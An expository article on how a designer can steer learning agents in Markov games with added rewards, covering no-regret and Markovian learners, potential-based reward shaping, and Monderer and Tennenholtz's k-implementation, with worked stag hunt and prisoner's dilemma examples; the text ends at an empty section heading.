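# Steering learning agents in Markov games with designer rewards, and why those rewards are assumed non-negative

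## Markov games, learning agents and a designer who adds rewards

A Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, every agent chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on all their actions. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", and computer scientists adopted it in the 1990s as a framework for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) with more than one learner.

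Steering is the problem of influencing such learners from outside the game. Agents who each learn to raise their own reward can settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could reach. A designer, such as a government that subsidises a new technology, may then add rewards to the game's own so that the agents' learning leads to a better outcome. Zhang, Farina and colleagues named the problem in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023). Papers also call the designer a mediator, a principal or a planner.

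Economists have worked on similar problems for decades. Mechanism design studies which rules lead self-interested people to a chosen outcome, and contract theory studies how to pay someone whose actions one cannot dictate. Both usually assume that people work out their best course of action. In steering, the agents follow a learning rule, and the designer has to consider how their behavior changes as they learn as well as where it could settle.

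### The game

In the finite-horizon version of Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty*, a Markov game has these parts:

- a set of N agents;
- a finite set of states, with a fixed starting state;
- a finite set of actions for each agent;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once all the agents have acted in the current one;
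- a reward function r for each agent, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

A Markov game lasts for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. At each step, all agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. One with a single state and a single step is a normal-form game, which can be written as a table of payoffs.

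The smallest useful example is of that last kind. In the stag hunt, two agents each choose between hunting a stag (H) and gathering (G). Bringing down the stag takes both of them, while gathering pays something whatever the other does. Huang and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the row agent's payoff first. (Theorems usually rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1.)

| | H | G |
|---|---|---|
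| **H** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **G** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They also give a technology example, in which G is a cheap but inferior means of transport or communication and H is a better one that stays expensive until enough people buy it.

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state and at every step. The value V of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there to the end of play if everyone follows their policies. The action value Q is the same total when the agent takes one particular action first and goes back to its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between the two:

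A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than the agent's current average behaviour in the same state. Suppose both agents in the stag hunt toss a fair coin to choose between hunting (H) and gathering (G). Hunting is then worth ½·5 + ½·0 = 2.5 and gathering ½·4 + ½·2 = 3. The state's value is the average of the two, 2.75, so H has an advantage of −0.25 and G an advantage of +0.25.

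With more than one state, a different action can become the better one. Suppose the agents play for two days. If both hunt on the first day, they find the stag's trail and play the same stag hunt on the second. Otherwise, each gets a reward of 1 on the second day whatever they do. If both choose by coin toss on both days, the second day is worth 2.75 to each agent with the trail and 1 without it. Hunting on the first day is then worth 2.5 + ½·2.75 + ½·1 = 4.375, while gathering is worth 3 + 1 = 4. The advantage of H rises from −0.25 in the one-day game to +0.1875. A designer can therefore also influence what agents do on the first day by changing their rewards on the second.

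A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Write Jₙ(π) for agent n's value at the start of play when everyone follows π. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

Jₙ(π) ≥ Jₙ(π′ₙ, π₋ₙ)

for every agent n and every alternative policy π′ₙ, where π₋ₙ stands for the unchanged policies of the others. In the stag hunt, an agent who leaves (H, H) for G drops from 5 to 4, and an agent who leaves (G, G) for H drops from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, and both agents prefer the first.

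An agent's best action depends on the probability q it assigns to the other agent hunting. Hunting pays 5q, and gathering pays 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q, so hunting is better only when q is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3 an agent is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium where both hunt with probability 2/3 and earn 10/3 each on average. Game theorists call (H, H) payoff-dominant because it pays both agents more, and (G, G) risk-dominant because G is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to hunt or gather.

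### Two kinds of learner

Whether the agents reach an equilibrium, and which one, depends on how they learn. If all the other agents hold their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and single-agent methods work. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that this reduction is exact, but that its premise fails whenever all the agents learn at once, because the others' policies keep changing. Work on steering mostly models the learners in one of two ways.

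The first is by their results. After T rounds an agent's regret is

max over x of Σₜ vₜ(x) − Σₜ vₜ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the strategy the agent played in round t, and vₜ(x) is what strategy x would have earned in that round against the others' actual play, with the designer's payments included. A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret, divided by T, goes to zero. Take an agent who gathers in ten rounds running. If its partner hunted in eight of them, the agent earned 8·4 + 2·2 = 36 and would have earned 40 by always hunting, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. If its partner gathered all ten times, its regret is zero. Two agents who gather for ever are therefore perfect no-regret learners. The property does nothing to get them out of the worse equilibrium.

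Zhang and colleagues assume this property and nothing more, which lets their results cover agents who are otherwise as awkward as they like. Huang and colleagues doubt that it suits every setting. Keeping regret low typically takes careful processing of the whole history of play, they argue, while people lean heavily on recent experience. They propose a second description, by what goes into the learner's decision. A Markovian agent is one whose next policy depends only on the current policies and rewards:

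πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r)

Here t counts rounds of learning, and each round can contain a full play of the game. The learning rule f may be random and may update the agents jointly. Earlier rounds affect the next update only through the current policies.

The standard example of a Markovian learner is natural policy gradient. It multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its scaled advantage and then rescales:

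πₜ₊₁(a | s) = πₜ(a | s) · exp(α Aₜ(s, a)) / Z

The learning rate α is a positive number, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. In a game, each agent computes its advantage by averaging over what the others do under their current policies. Suppose the two coin-tossers from before use α = 0.01, the rate in Huang and colleagues' stag hunt experiment. H has an advantage of −0.25, so its weight becomes 0.5 · exp(−0.0025), while the weight of G becomes 0.5 · exp(0.0025). After rescaling, the probability of hunting falls from 0.5 to 0.49875. Both agents make this change, so each now has a partner who is slightly less likely to hunt, which makes hunting slightly worse in the next round.

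For very small α these steps trace out the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology for how the shares of competing types change in a population. If p is an agent's own probability of hunting and q is its partner's, the stag hunt gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2)

and the direction of movement depends only on whether q is above 2/3. Two agents who both start below 2/3 end at (G, G). Two who both start above it end at (H, H). If one starts above and the other below, the reluctant one becomes keener while the keen one loses heart, and the outcome depends on who moves faster. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, found the exact boundary for these same payoffs. An agent who starts at one half needs a partner who starts above roughly 0.81. Over all possible starting points, 73.64% lead to (G, G).

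Random experimentation also fails to lead agents reliably to the better outcome. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs (4 each for a joint hunt, 3 for gathering, 1 for a lone hunter) in which the agents revise their actions one at a time and occasionally pick the worse one by mistake. The pair spends about 43% of its time with both gathering when mistakes are frequent, and 99.995% when they are very rare. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more data or a larger network would not solve this problem, and that some device has to select the equilibrium. A designer can use rewards for this purpose.

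Some learners are both Markovian and no-regret, but neither class contains the other. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) observes that the natural policy gradient formula is identical to multiplicative weights, a classical no-regret algorithm. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) gives the same form for each agent in a Markov game. In a one-state game, a natural policy gradient learner therefore has vanishing regret as long as α is suitably small for the number of rounds. When α is very large, the update approaches the greedy choice, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) describes. The agent is still Markovian, but an opponent who keeps switching can prevent its regret from vanishing. Conversely, many no-regret algorithms keep track of all past payoffs,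 which a Markovian agent by definition cannot do. A designer therefore cannot assume that a guarantee for one class of learner holds for the other.

### What the designer wants

In each round the designer sets a steering reward uₜ for each agent, which may depend on the state and on everyone's actions. The agents then learn from r + uₜ instead of r:

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(· | πₜ, r + uₜ)

The designer does not change the transition probabilities and cannot order the agents to take particular actions. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) adds designer rewards to the players' payoffs in the same way for normal-form games.

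If the designer gives each coin-tosser a bonus of 1 for hunting, H is worth 3.5 against 3 for G. Its advantage is then +0.25, and the natural policy gradient step raises the probability of hunting to 0.50125 instead of lowering it to 0.49875. The bonus also lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3. With α = 0.01, both agents pass the original threshold of 2/3 after about 96 rounds, by which point the pair have received an expected total of about 110 in bonuses, and the designer can stop paying. A bonus of 1 whichever action an agent takes would leave the advantages unchanged, so the agents would learn just as before. This is why Huang and colleagues single out such uniform increases as waste.

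The designer wants a small steering gap and a small steering cost. The steering gap is how far the agents' behaviour is from the outcome the designer wants. Huang and colleagues measure it at the end of the run, as the best score any policy could achieve on the designer's goal minus the score of the agents' final policy. If the goal is the sum of the agents' own payoffs, (H, H) scores 10, and agents who finish at (G, G) leave a gap of 6. Zhang and colleagues measure the gap over the entire run. Their directness gap adds up the absolute differences between how often each outcome occurred and how often it should have occurred. If the agents should always play (H, H), a hundred rounds with ninety at (H, H) and ten at (G, G) give a directness gap of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If those ten rounds came first and the agents have hunted reliably since, the gap that Huang and colleagues measure is zero.

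The steering cost is the total steering reward the agents receive. Huang and colleagues sum the expected rewards over all agents and rounds, under the policies the agents are following at the time, and treat this cost as secondary to the gap. Zhang and colleagues require the average payment per round to go to zero, though the total can keep growing. For example, a designer who has paid 100 after 10,000 rounds has paid an average of 0.01 per round. They also distinguish two limits a designer might face, a cap on the largest single payment in each round and a budget for all payments combined. With neither limit, the problem is trivial, because the designer can pay the agents enough to produce the desired outcome.

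Whether the payments can fade out depends on the target. (H, H) is already an equilibrium, so agents who have reached it have no reason to leave. If the designer wanted (H, G) instead, the hunter would earn 0 but could earn 2 by gathering, and the gatherer would earn 4 but could earn 5 by hunting. To keep them there, the designer would have to pay the hunter at least 2 and the gatherer at least 1 in every round, indefinitely. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves that in two-player games some targets cannot be reached when total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds. It also derives a lower bound on the constant payment per round that such targets need.

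Cost also depends on the difference between promised and realised payment. A steering reward is a schedule that sets an amount for every possible outcome, but only one outcome occurs. If the designer offers the row agent 1 for the outcome (H, G) and nothing otherwise, and the agents play (H, H), the promised payment was 1 and the realised payment is 0. If each agent chooses by a fair coin toss, (H, G) occurs a quarter of the time and the expected realised payment is 0.25. The agents' learning responds to the whole schedule, including amounts that are seldom paid. Zhang and colleagues state that their requirement of vanishing payments applies to what the designer actually pays, not to the largest amount offered, which allows some payment rules to solve the stag hunt almost for free.

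Most of this work, up to and including *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), requires the designer's reward u to lie between 0 and a cap, written P or U_max, so the designer may pay the agents but never fine them. Canyakmaz and colleagues instead restrict the designer's signal to a chosen set and penalise its squared size, with no general rule about its sign.

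## Reward shaping that preserves equilibria and reward shaping that changes them

Engineers were adding rewards to learning systems long before anyone called it steering. A robot rewarded only for reaching a goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so its designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and its original aim was only to speed up learning, without changing which behaviour is best.

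Reward shaping is easy to get wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) illustrates the same problem with a short row of positions in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, one move forward and one move back give a total of (3 − 1) − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

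### Potential-based shaping

The cure is to charge for the way back whatever the designer paid for the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies rewards once for every step of delay. (The finite games described so far have γ = 1.) If the potential rises by 3 with each position nearer the goal, a move forward earns 3 extra and a move back loses 3. The round trip costs 2 again, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

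The general proof takes one line. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its extra rewards, discounted, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes if the final state has potential zero, or if play continues forever with γ < 1 and bounded potentials. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent's first move. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

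Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other change except rescaling all the rewards is safe unless one knows more about the environment. Other additions may still be safe in a particular environment.

With several agents, shaping must preserve the set of Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, hold the other agents' policies fixed and apply the telescoping sum to the remaining agent. Its return shifts by a constant, so a deviation that did not increase its return before shaping does not increase it afterward. The argument applies to each agent separately, so potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria no matter how many agents receive it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the converse for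 Markov games as well, that shaping of any other form may alter the equilibria of some game.

In the one-shot stag hunt, a potential-based reward cannot favor one outcome over another. Play begins in one state and then ends, so the reward is −Φ(s₀) whatever the players do. The bonus of 1 for hunting, which lowered the threshold for hunting from 2/3 to 1/3, is not potential-based. It changed the equilibria because the mixed equilibrium moved with the threshold.

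### The same equilibria, a different destination

Preserving the set of equilibria does not determine which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch with a reward of 9 and a risky branch, where both agents then choose between two actions. The reward is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. The agents were Q-learners, which keep updating a table of estimated action values and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

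| Added reward | Outcome over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | matching 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favour matching | matching 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour a mismatch | matching 0%; the agents settle on the safe branch |
| Bonuses for a mismatch, not potential-based | the agents learn to mismatch |

The helpful potentials were 5 at the start, 10 on the risky branch, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. An agent therefore receives shaping rewards of +5, +5 and −15 on the way through a match, +5 and −10 through a mismatch, and −5 and 0 on the safe branch. Each route totals −5 because the intermediate potentials cancel. The misleading potentials could drive the agents away from matching, but they could not make the agents settle on a mismatch, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium of the game. A plain bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatch could do so, because it would raise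 the mismatch reward from −10 to 20, above the 10 for a match.

Shaping rewards that always total −5 can still affect where two learners settle, because they change the learners' early choices. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials. The shaping therefore acts as a set of initial estimates of which states are worth visiting. Given enough exploration, a lone Q-learner eventually corrects mistaken estimates, so they only delay its learning. When there are two learners, each learns partly from the other's early choices, and by the time they correct their estimates, they may have settled on different strategies than they would have without shaping.

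This influence depends on the learner. Potential-based shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) under every policy, as Klassen notes for the single-agent case, and the same holds for each agent in a Markov game while the others' policies are fixed. The advantage Q − V therefore does not change. An agent that follows natural policy gradient with exact advantages makes the same updates with or without the shaping, so no choice of potentials can steer it. The shaping also leaves an agent's regret unchanged, because it shifts every strategy's payoff in a round by the same amount. Agents that must estimate their advantages from experience can still respond to the shaping, because the potentials can affect the errors in their early estimates.

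### Adding a constant

In the one-shot stag hunt, a bonus that was the same for every action had no effect on the coin-tossers. The same holds in any game with a fixed number of steps. If a designer adds a constant c to an agent's reward at one step, regardless of the state and everyone's actions, the agent's total reward rises by c however the game is played. Q and V both rise by c up to and including that step, so the advantages and the natural policy gradient updates are unchanged. The constant may differ between agents and between steps, and a designer can add large enough constants to a schedule of bonuses and fines to make every entry non-negative.

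In a one-shot game, the added reward can depend on the other agents' actions without changing the equilibria. Garrido-Merchán proves this for "difference rewards" in games where all agents have the same payoff. Each agent receives the team's payoff minus what the team would have earned had that agent taken some default action. The agent cannot influence the amount subtracted, so its ranking of its own actions does not change. The same subtraction works in the stag hunt. With gathering as the default, hunting is worth 5 − 4 = 1 beside a hunter and 0 − 2 = −2 beside a gatherer, while gathering is always worth 0. As before, hunting is better only when the partner hunts with probability above 2/3.

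The constant must be the same in all states that the agents can choose between. Suppose that in the two-day stag hunt the designer adds 1 to every second-day reward in the state without the trail. This does not affect the choice between actions on that day, because both gain equally. But for agents who toss a coin each day, hunting on the first day is now worth 2.5 + ½·2.75 + ½·2 = 4.875, and gathering is worth 3 + 2 = 5. The advantage of hunting falls from +0.1875 to −0.0625, and the agents begin to learn to gather on the first day.

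Potential-based shaping would pair that bonus with a penalty of 1 for arriving in the state without the trail. The first-day values would then return to 4.375 and 4, and the agents would behave as they did originally.

Adding a uniform constant to the reward at every step can also do harm if the agents control how long an episode lasts. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, an agent in a grid receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. A 10-step route scores −10 and a 50-step route scores −50. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes these totals to +10 and +50, so the agent does better by staying away from the goal. A constant c adds c times the episode length to the total reward, and this amount is the same for all policies only if their episodes are equally long. Work on steering that assumes a fixed horizon avoids this problem.

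### Shaping that changes the game

Designers often object to the original equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and no potential-based reward will change that.

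If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects, and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The steering reward is the other player's payoff, which is 3 per player in each round of mutual cooperation. A bonus of slightly more than 2 for cooperating would also work. Either way, the designer has to keep providing the reward, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

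Summing the agents' rewards also works in the stag hunt, and the designer can stop adding rewards once both agents hunt, because (H, H) is already an equilibrium of the original game. With summed rewards, gathering is worth 4 whatever the partner does, while hunting is worth 10 if the partner hunts and 4 if the partner gathers. Hunting is therefore better whenever there is any chance that the partner hunts, whereas in the original game that probability had to exceed 2/3.

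Fines can also change a game. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a classic traffic problem with two roads, one with a fixed cost of 1 per driver and one whose cost per driver equals x, the fraction of drivers who use it. Everyone takes the second road because it never costs more than the first, so everyone incurs a cost of 1. An even split would lower the average cost to 0.75. A toll of x on the second road raises its cost to 2x, and drivers then choose to split evenly. Garrido-Merchán classes the toll as reward shaping that is not potential-based.

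*The Game Changer Problem* (2026) rewrites the payoffs, choosing each entry from a discrete set, so that a target becomes the only equilibrium. A policymaker could use this to encourage volunteering, or an attacker could use it to control the players. A designer may also want to keep one equilibrium and disturb others. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) penalises policies whose response depends on whether the previous move was cooperation or defection, since such responses can sustain collusion. The equilibrium of the single-round game does not depend on history, so it incurs no penalty and remains a resting point for the learners.

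### Automated shaping

Choosing good potentials or bonuses by hand is laborious, so much recent work automates it. Because these added rewards exist only during training and nobody has to fund them, the methods aim for faster learning or better final performance and do not consider steering cost.

Many reward design methods train a single agent, so there are no equilibria to preserve or change. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asks that a designed reward preserve the optimal policy, be easy to interpret and be informative for the learner, and develops a teacher that revises the rewards as the learner's policy changes. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) adapts auxiliary rewards for robots automatically. Compared with expert-designed rewards, it made training 35% faster for navigation in tight spaces and three times as fast for off-road driving. In trials with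 a physical robot, it succeeded five times out of five, while the expert-designed rewards succeeded twice.

With several agents, one cautious option is to have the program learn the potentials while keeping the potential-based form. Early proofs assumed fixed potentials, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) addressed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. The sum still telescopes if each potential is indexed by time and the designer subtracts at the next step exactly the value just added. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this. It scores each agent's contribution to a team, updates the scores during training and adds them as a changing potential, aiming to preserve the Nash equilibria. Such guarantees can fail in practice. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) examines when they still hold under common techniques such as reward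 normalisation and the reuse of stored experience, and considers it an open question how fast rewards can adapt before the learner becomes unstable.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, also want to preserve equilibria, but without using a potential function. Their method replaces the original reward with a learned one meant to rank every pair of trajectories in the same order. They prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the ranking matches exactly for each agent, with the others' policies fixed and a deterministic environment. The proof also assumes that the others' policies are deterministic, and without that assumption the equilibria can change. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff for a joint hunt from 5 to 100 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but hunting becomes worthwhile when the partner hunts with probability above about 0.02. The two pure equilibria remain, but the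 mixed one moves, which shifts the boundary that determines where many learners end up.

Abboud and Gal tested the method on 8, 16 and 32 agents finding paths through a crowded grid. When the agents received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps, the learned rewards generally beat both no shaping and a hand-made potential based on distance. When the agents received reward at every step, the learned rewards gave no advantage. With too little exploration, some agents stepped back and forth to collect a small reward every other move, much as in the bicycle example.

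In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), a language model writes shaping rewards as short programs for pairs of agents that cook and deliver soup in a simulated kitchen. The paper offers no guarantee about equilibria. Urgun and Gungor train agents from scratch on each candidate program and keep the program whose agents earn the most of the original task reward, so a program that only teaches agents to collect bonuses should not be selected. After two generations of four candidates, the average task return rose from 13 to 153 in a kitchen built around a ring-shaped corridor, and from 32 to 103 in one where the cooks must hand ingredients to each other. The paper reports variation across evaluation episodes but not across repeated training runs, so part of the gain may come from selecting a lucky run.

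## Payments that are promised but not paid: k-implementation

In the stag hunt, a bonus of 1 for hunting (H) moves the coin-tossers towards (H, H), but the designer goes on paying it after they arrive, until the offer ends. An offer tied to a different outcome avoids this. Suppose the designer promises each agent 3 for hunting while its partner gathers (G), and nothing otherwise. An agent's payoffs become:

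| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 5 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| **G** | 4 | 2 |

Hunting now earns each agent more whatever its partner does, so both hunt, and the designer owes them nothing at (H, H). The offer insures each agent against hunting alone, and any amount above 2 would be enough.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, set out the general theory of such offers. Their designer, whom they call an interested party, cannot change the rules of the existing game, forbid actions or make agents pay, and can only promise non-negative payments that depend on the outcome. In their first example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves, and each earns 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. To separate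 them, the designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 is then better off on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 is better off on the slow one whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the designer pays nothing.

### The cost of a single outcome

Write rₙ(x) for agent n's own payoff at outcome x, and uₙ(x) ≥ 0 for the payment that the designer promises agent n there. One action dominates another if it earns at least as much against everything the other agents might do, and strictly more against something. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that agents avoid dominated actions, and nothing more about how they reason. A schedule of promises k-implements a set of outcomes if, once the agents count the promises in their payoffs,

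- undominated actions lead only to outcomes in the set, and
- the designer pays at most k in total at any outcome they lead to.

The number k limits only realised payments. For outcomes that undominated actions rule out, the designer can promise any amount.

To find the smallest k for a single outcome z, start with one agent. Its part of z, written zₙ, has to dominate all its other actions. A payment for any other action would only make this harder, so the designer promises money for zₙ alone. Against each combination x₋ₙ of the other agents' actions, the promise has to cover the most that agent n could gain by switching:

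uₙ(zₙ, x₋ₙ) ≥ max over xₙ of [rₙ(xₙ, x₋ₙ) − rₙ(zₙ, x₋ₙ)]

The other agents will in fact play z₋ₙ, because their parts of z are dominant too, so only the promise for that case falls due. Adding up over the agents gives

k(z) = Σₙ max over xₙ of [rₙ(xₙ, z₋ₙ) − rₙ(zₙ, z₋ₙ)]

The cost of an outcome is therefore the sum of what each agent could gain by being the only one to deviate. Dominance also requires zₙ to be strictly better in at least one case, which the designer can arrange for free by promising a larger payment in a case that will not occur.

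The last formula in the original proof contains a small error. It allows the promised payments that nobody collects to exceed the payment due at z by any positive amount, however small. In the stag hunt, a promise of 0.1 would satisfy the formula, but a player who hunts beside a gatherer would then earn 0.1, compared with 2 for gathering. The error doesn't affect the cost formula.

In a pure Nash equilibrium no agent gains by deviating, so every term of the sum is zero. Conversely, an outcome costs nothing to implement only if it is an equilibrium. The designer can therefore implement any pure equilibrium for free, including a bad one. In the stag hunt, (H, H) and (G, G) are both free, while (H, G) costs 2 for the hunter and 1 for the gatherer, the same amounts as before. Promising slightly more than 1 for gathering beside a hunter makes gathering dominant, and this is a smaller promise than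 the better equilibrium, (H, H), needs.

### Paying for cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Each player earns 3 there and could earn 5 by defecting, so the formula gives a cost of 2 per player. One schedule that achieves it promises a cooperator 2 if the other player cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
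|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

The designer never pays the 1.5 but pays the 2 to both players in every round. A hundred rounds of cooperation cost 400.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the agents gain. *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments* (Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) defines the leverage of an outcome as the improvement in the agents' total payoff minus the designer's payments. Here the total rises from 2 to 6 and the payments are 4, so the leverage is zero.

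It is positive in their version of the dilemma, in which the police question two of Al Capone's bank robbers. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both testify, each gets three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other gets four. Capone promises each man money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years if only he stays silent. Silence becomes the best choice. Together the men serve four fewer years than if both had testified, and Capone pays them the equivalent of two.

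The police can make promises as well. Each robber can also confess to the robbery, which gives the police enough evidence to imprison both men for four years. Nobody would normally choose this. The police chief now offers a man who confesses two years off if his accomplice testifies against him, and freedom plus a share of the loot if his accomplice stays silent. Confessing becomes the best choice for both. Since both confess, the chief owes neither man anything, and they serve eight years in total instead of the six they would have served if both had testified.

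### What the argument needs

The agents have to believe the promise, so a designer who expects to pay nothing must still be able to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe reliability as the designer's only source of power. In the stag hunt, an agent who expects the designer to honour the promise of 3 with probability β values it at 3β. If β is below 2/3, hunting alone is worth less than the 2 from gathering, so hunting is no longer dominant. Doubling the promise would lower the threshold to 1/3, if the agent does not find the larger promise less believable.

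The designer also has to know the agents' payoffs, whereas each agent needs to know only its own. At an equilibrium, the designer can guard against mistakes cheaply by adding a wide margin to promises that nobody will collect. Away from equilibrium, the margin costs money. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) shows how much work the cost formula can require in practice. In the paper, a city wants a robotaxi operator and a public transit operator to run their services in a way that suits the public. The payment is the sum of two deviation gains, and finding each one requires working out an operator's most profitable prices, routes or timetables while passengers and traffic respond. Li and colleagues compute upper bounds on those best responses, so that a payment based on them is certain to be large enough.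 In their case study of Manhattan, the main source of misaligned incentives changes with the level of congestion. With this method, the city does not have to predict which equilibrium the operators would reach under each possible policy.

Private information can make a behavior impossible to implement, however much the designer promises to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent may be of two types, and the designer, who cannot tell them apart, wants one to choose action U and the other D. The first type chooses U only if the promise for U exceeds the promise for D by at least 7, and the second chooses D only if the promise for D exceeds the promise for U by at least 1, so no schedule of promises works for both. They find an exception in certain auctions of several goods, where the designer can check only that a bid has the recommended form, and a buyer could still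 misstate its values within that form. If the auction never gives buyers goods that add nothing to the value they bid, no buyer gains by misstating its values, and the designer can implement the corresponding equilibria without paying anything.

The designer must also observe what the agents do. This is harder if the target is random, since one observed action does not reveal the probabilities behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer draw an outcome from the desired distribution, privately recommend to each agent its action in that outcome, and promise a large payment to any agent who follows the recommendation while another does not. If everyone follows, the designer pays nothing. This works for every correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution of recommendations where no agent can gain by being the only one to disobey. Mixed Nash equilibria are a special case,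 so it works for them too. With the two service providers, the designer could toss a coin to decide who gets the fast one, and each agent would earn 5 on average.

In a Markov game, what an agent chooses is a whole policy. The deviation gain in the cost formula is then

max over π′ₙ of Jₙ(π′ₙ, π₋ₙ) − Jₙ(π)

When the other agents' policies are fixed, finding one agent's best deviation is a single-agent decision problem, so a designer who knows the game can compute the cost with standard methods. Carrying out the scheme is harder because its promises depend on what agents would have done in states that play never reached. Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to games with several moves and to no-regret learners.

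The zero cost of an equilibrium also assumes that agents avoid dominated actions from the start, but learners take time to do so. With the promise of 3, hunting is worth exactly 1 more than gathering, whatever the partner's probability of hunting. If the coin-tossers follow natural policy gradient with α = 0.01, they pass the original threshold of 2/3 after about 70 rounds. By then the designer has paid them an expected total of about 101, because one of them often hunts alone. The plain bonus of 1 for hunting took 96 rounds and cost about 110. If the promise stays in place forever, the expected total levels off near 300 as lone hunting becomes rare, while the plain bonus would eventually cost 2 per round.

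Monderer and Tennenholtz mention two further risks, failures and collusion. If each stag hunter gathers by mistake 1% of the time, the promise of 3 costs about 0.06 per round indefinitely. Players can gain by colluding when promises are too generous. Two hunters earn 10 by hunting together and 4 plus the promise if one hunts while the other gathers, so with a promise above 6 they could do better by taking turns to hunt alone. The promises of 10 to the users of the two service providers create the same problem. If both users choose the fast provider, they collect 3 + 3 + 10 = 16 between them, compared with 10 when they separate. Promises of slightly more than 1 and 4 would have separated them without making collusion profitable.

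### Sets of outcomes and computational hardness

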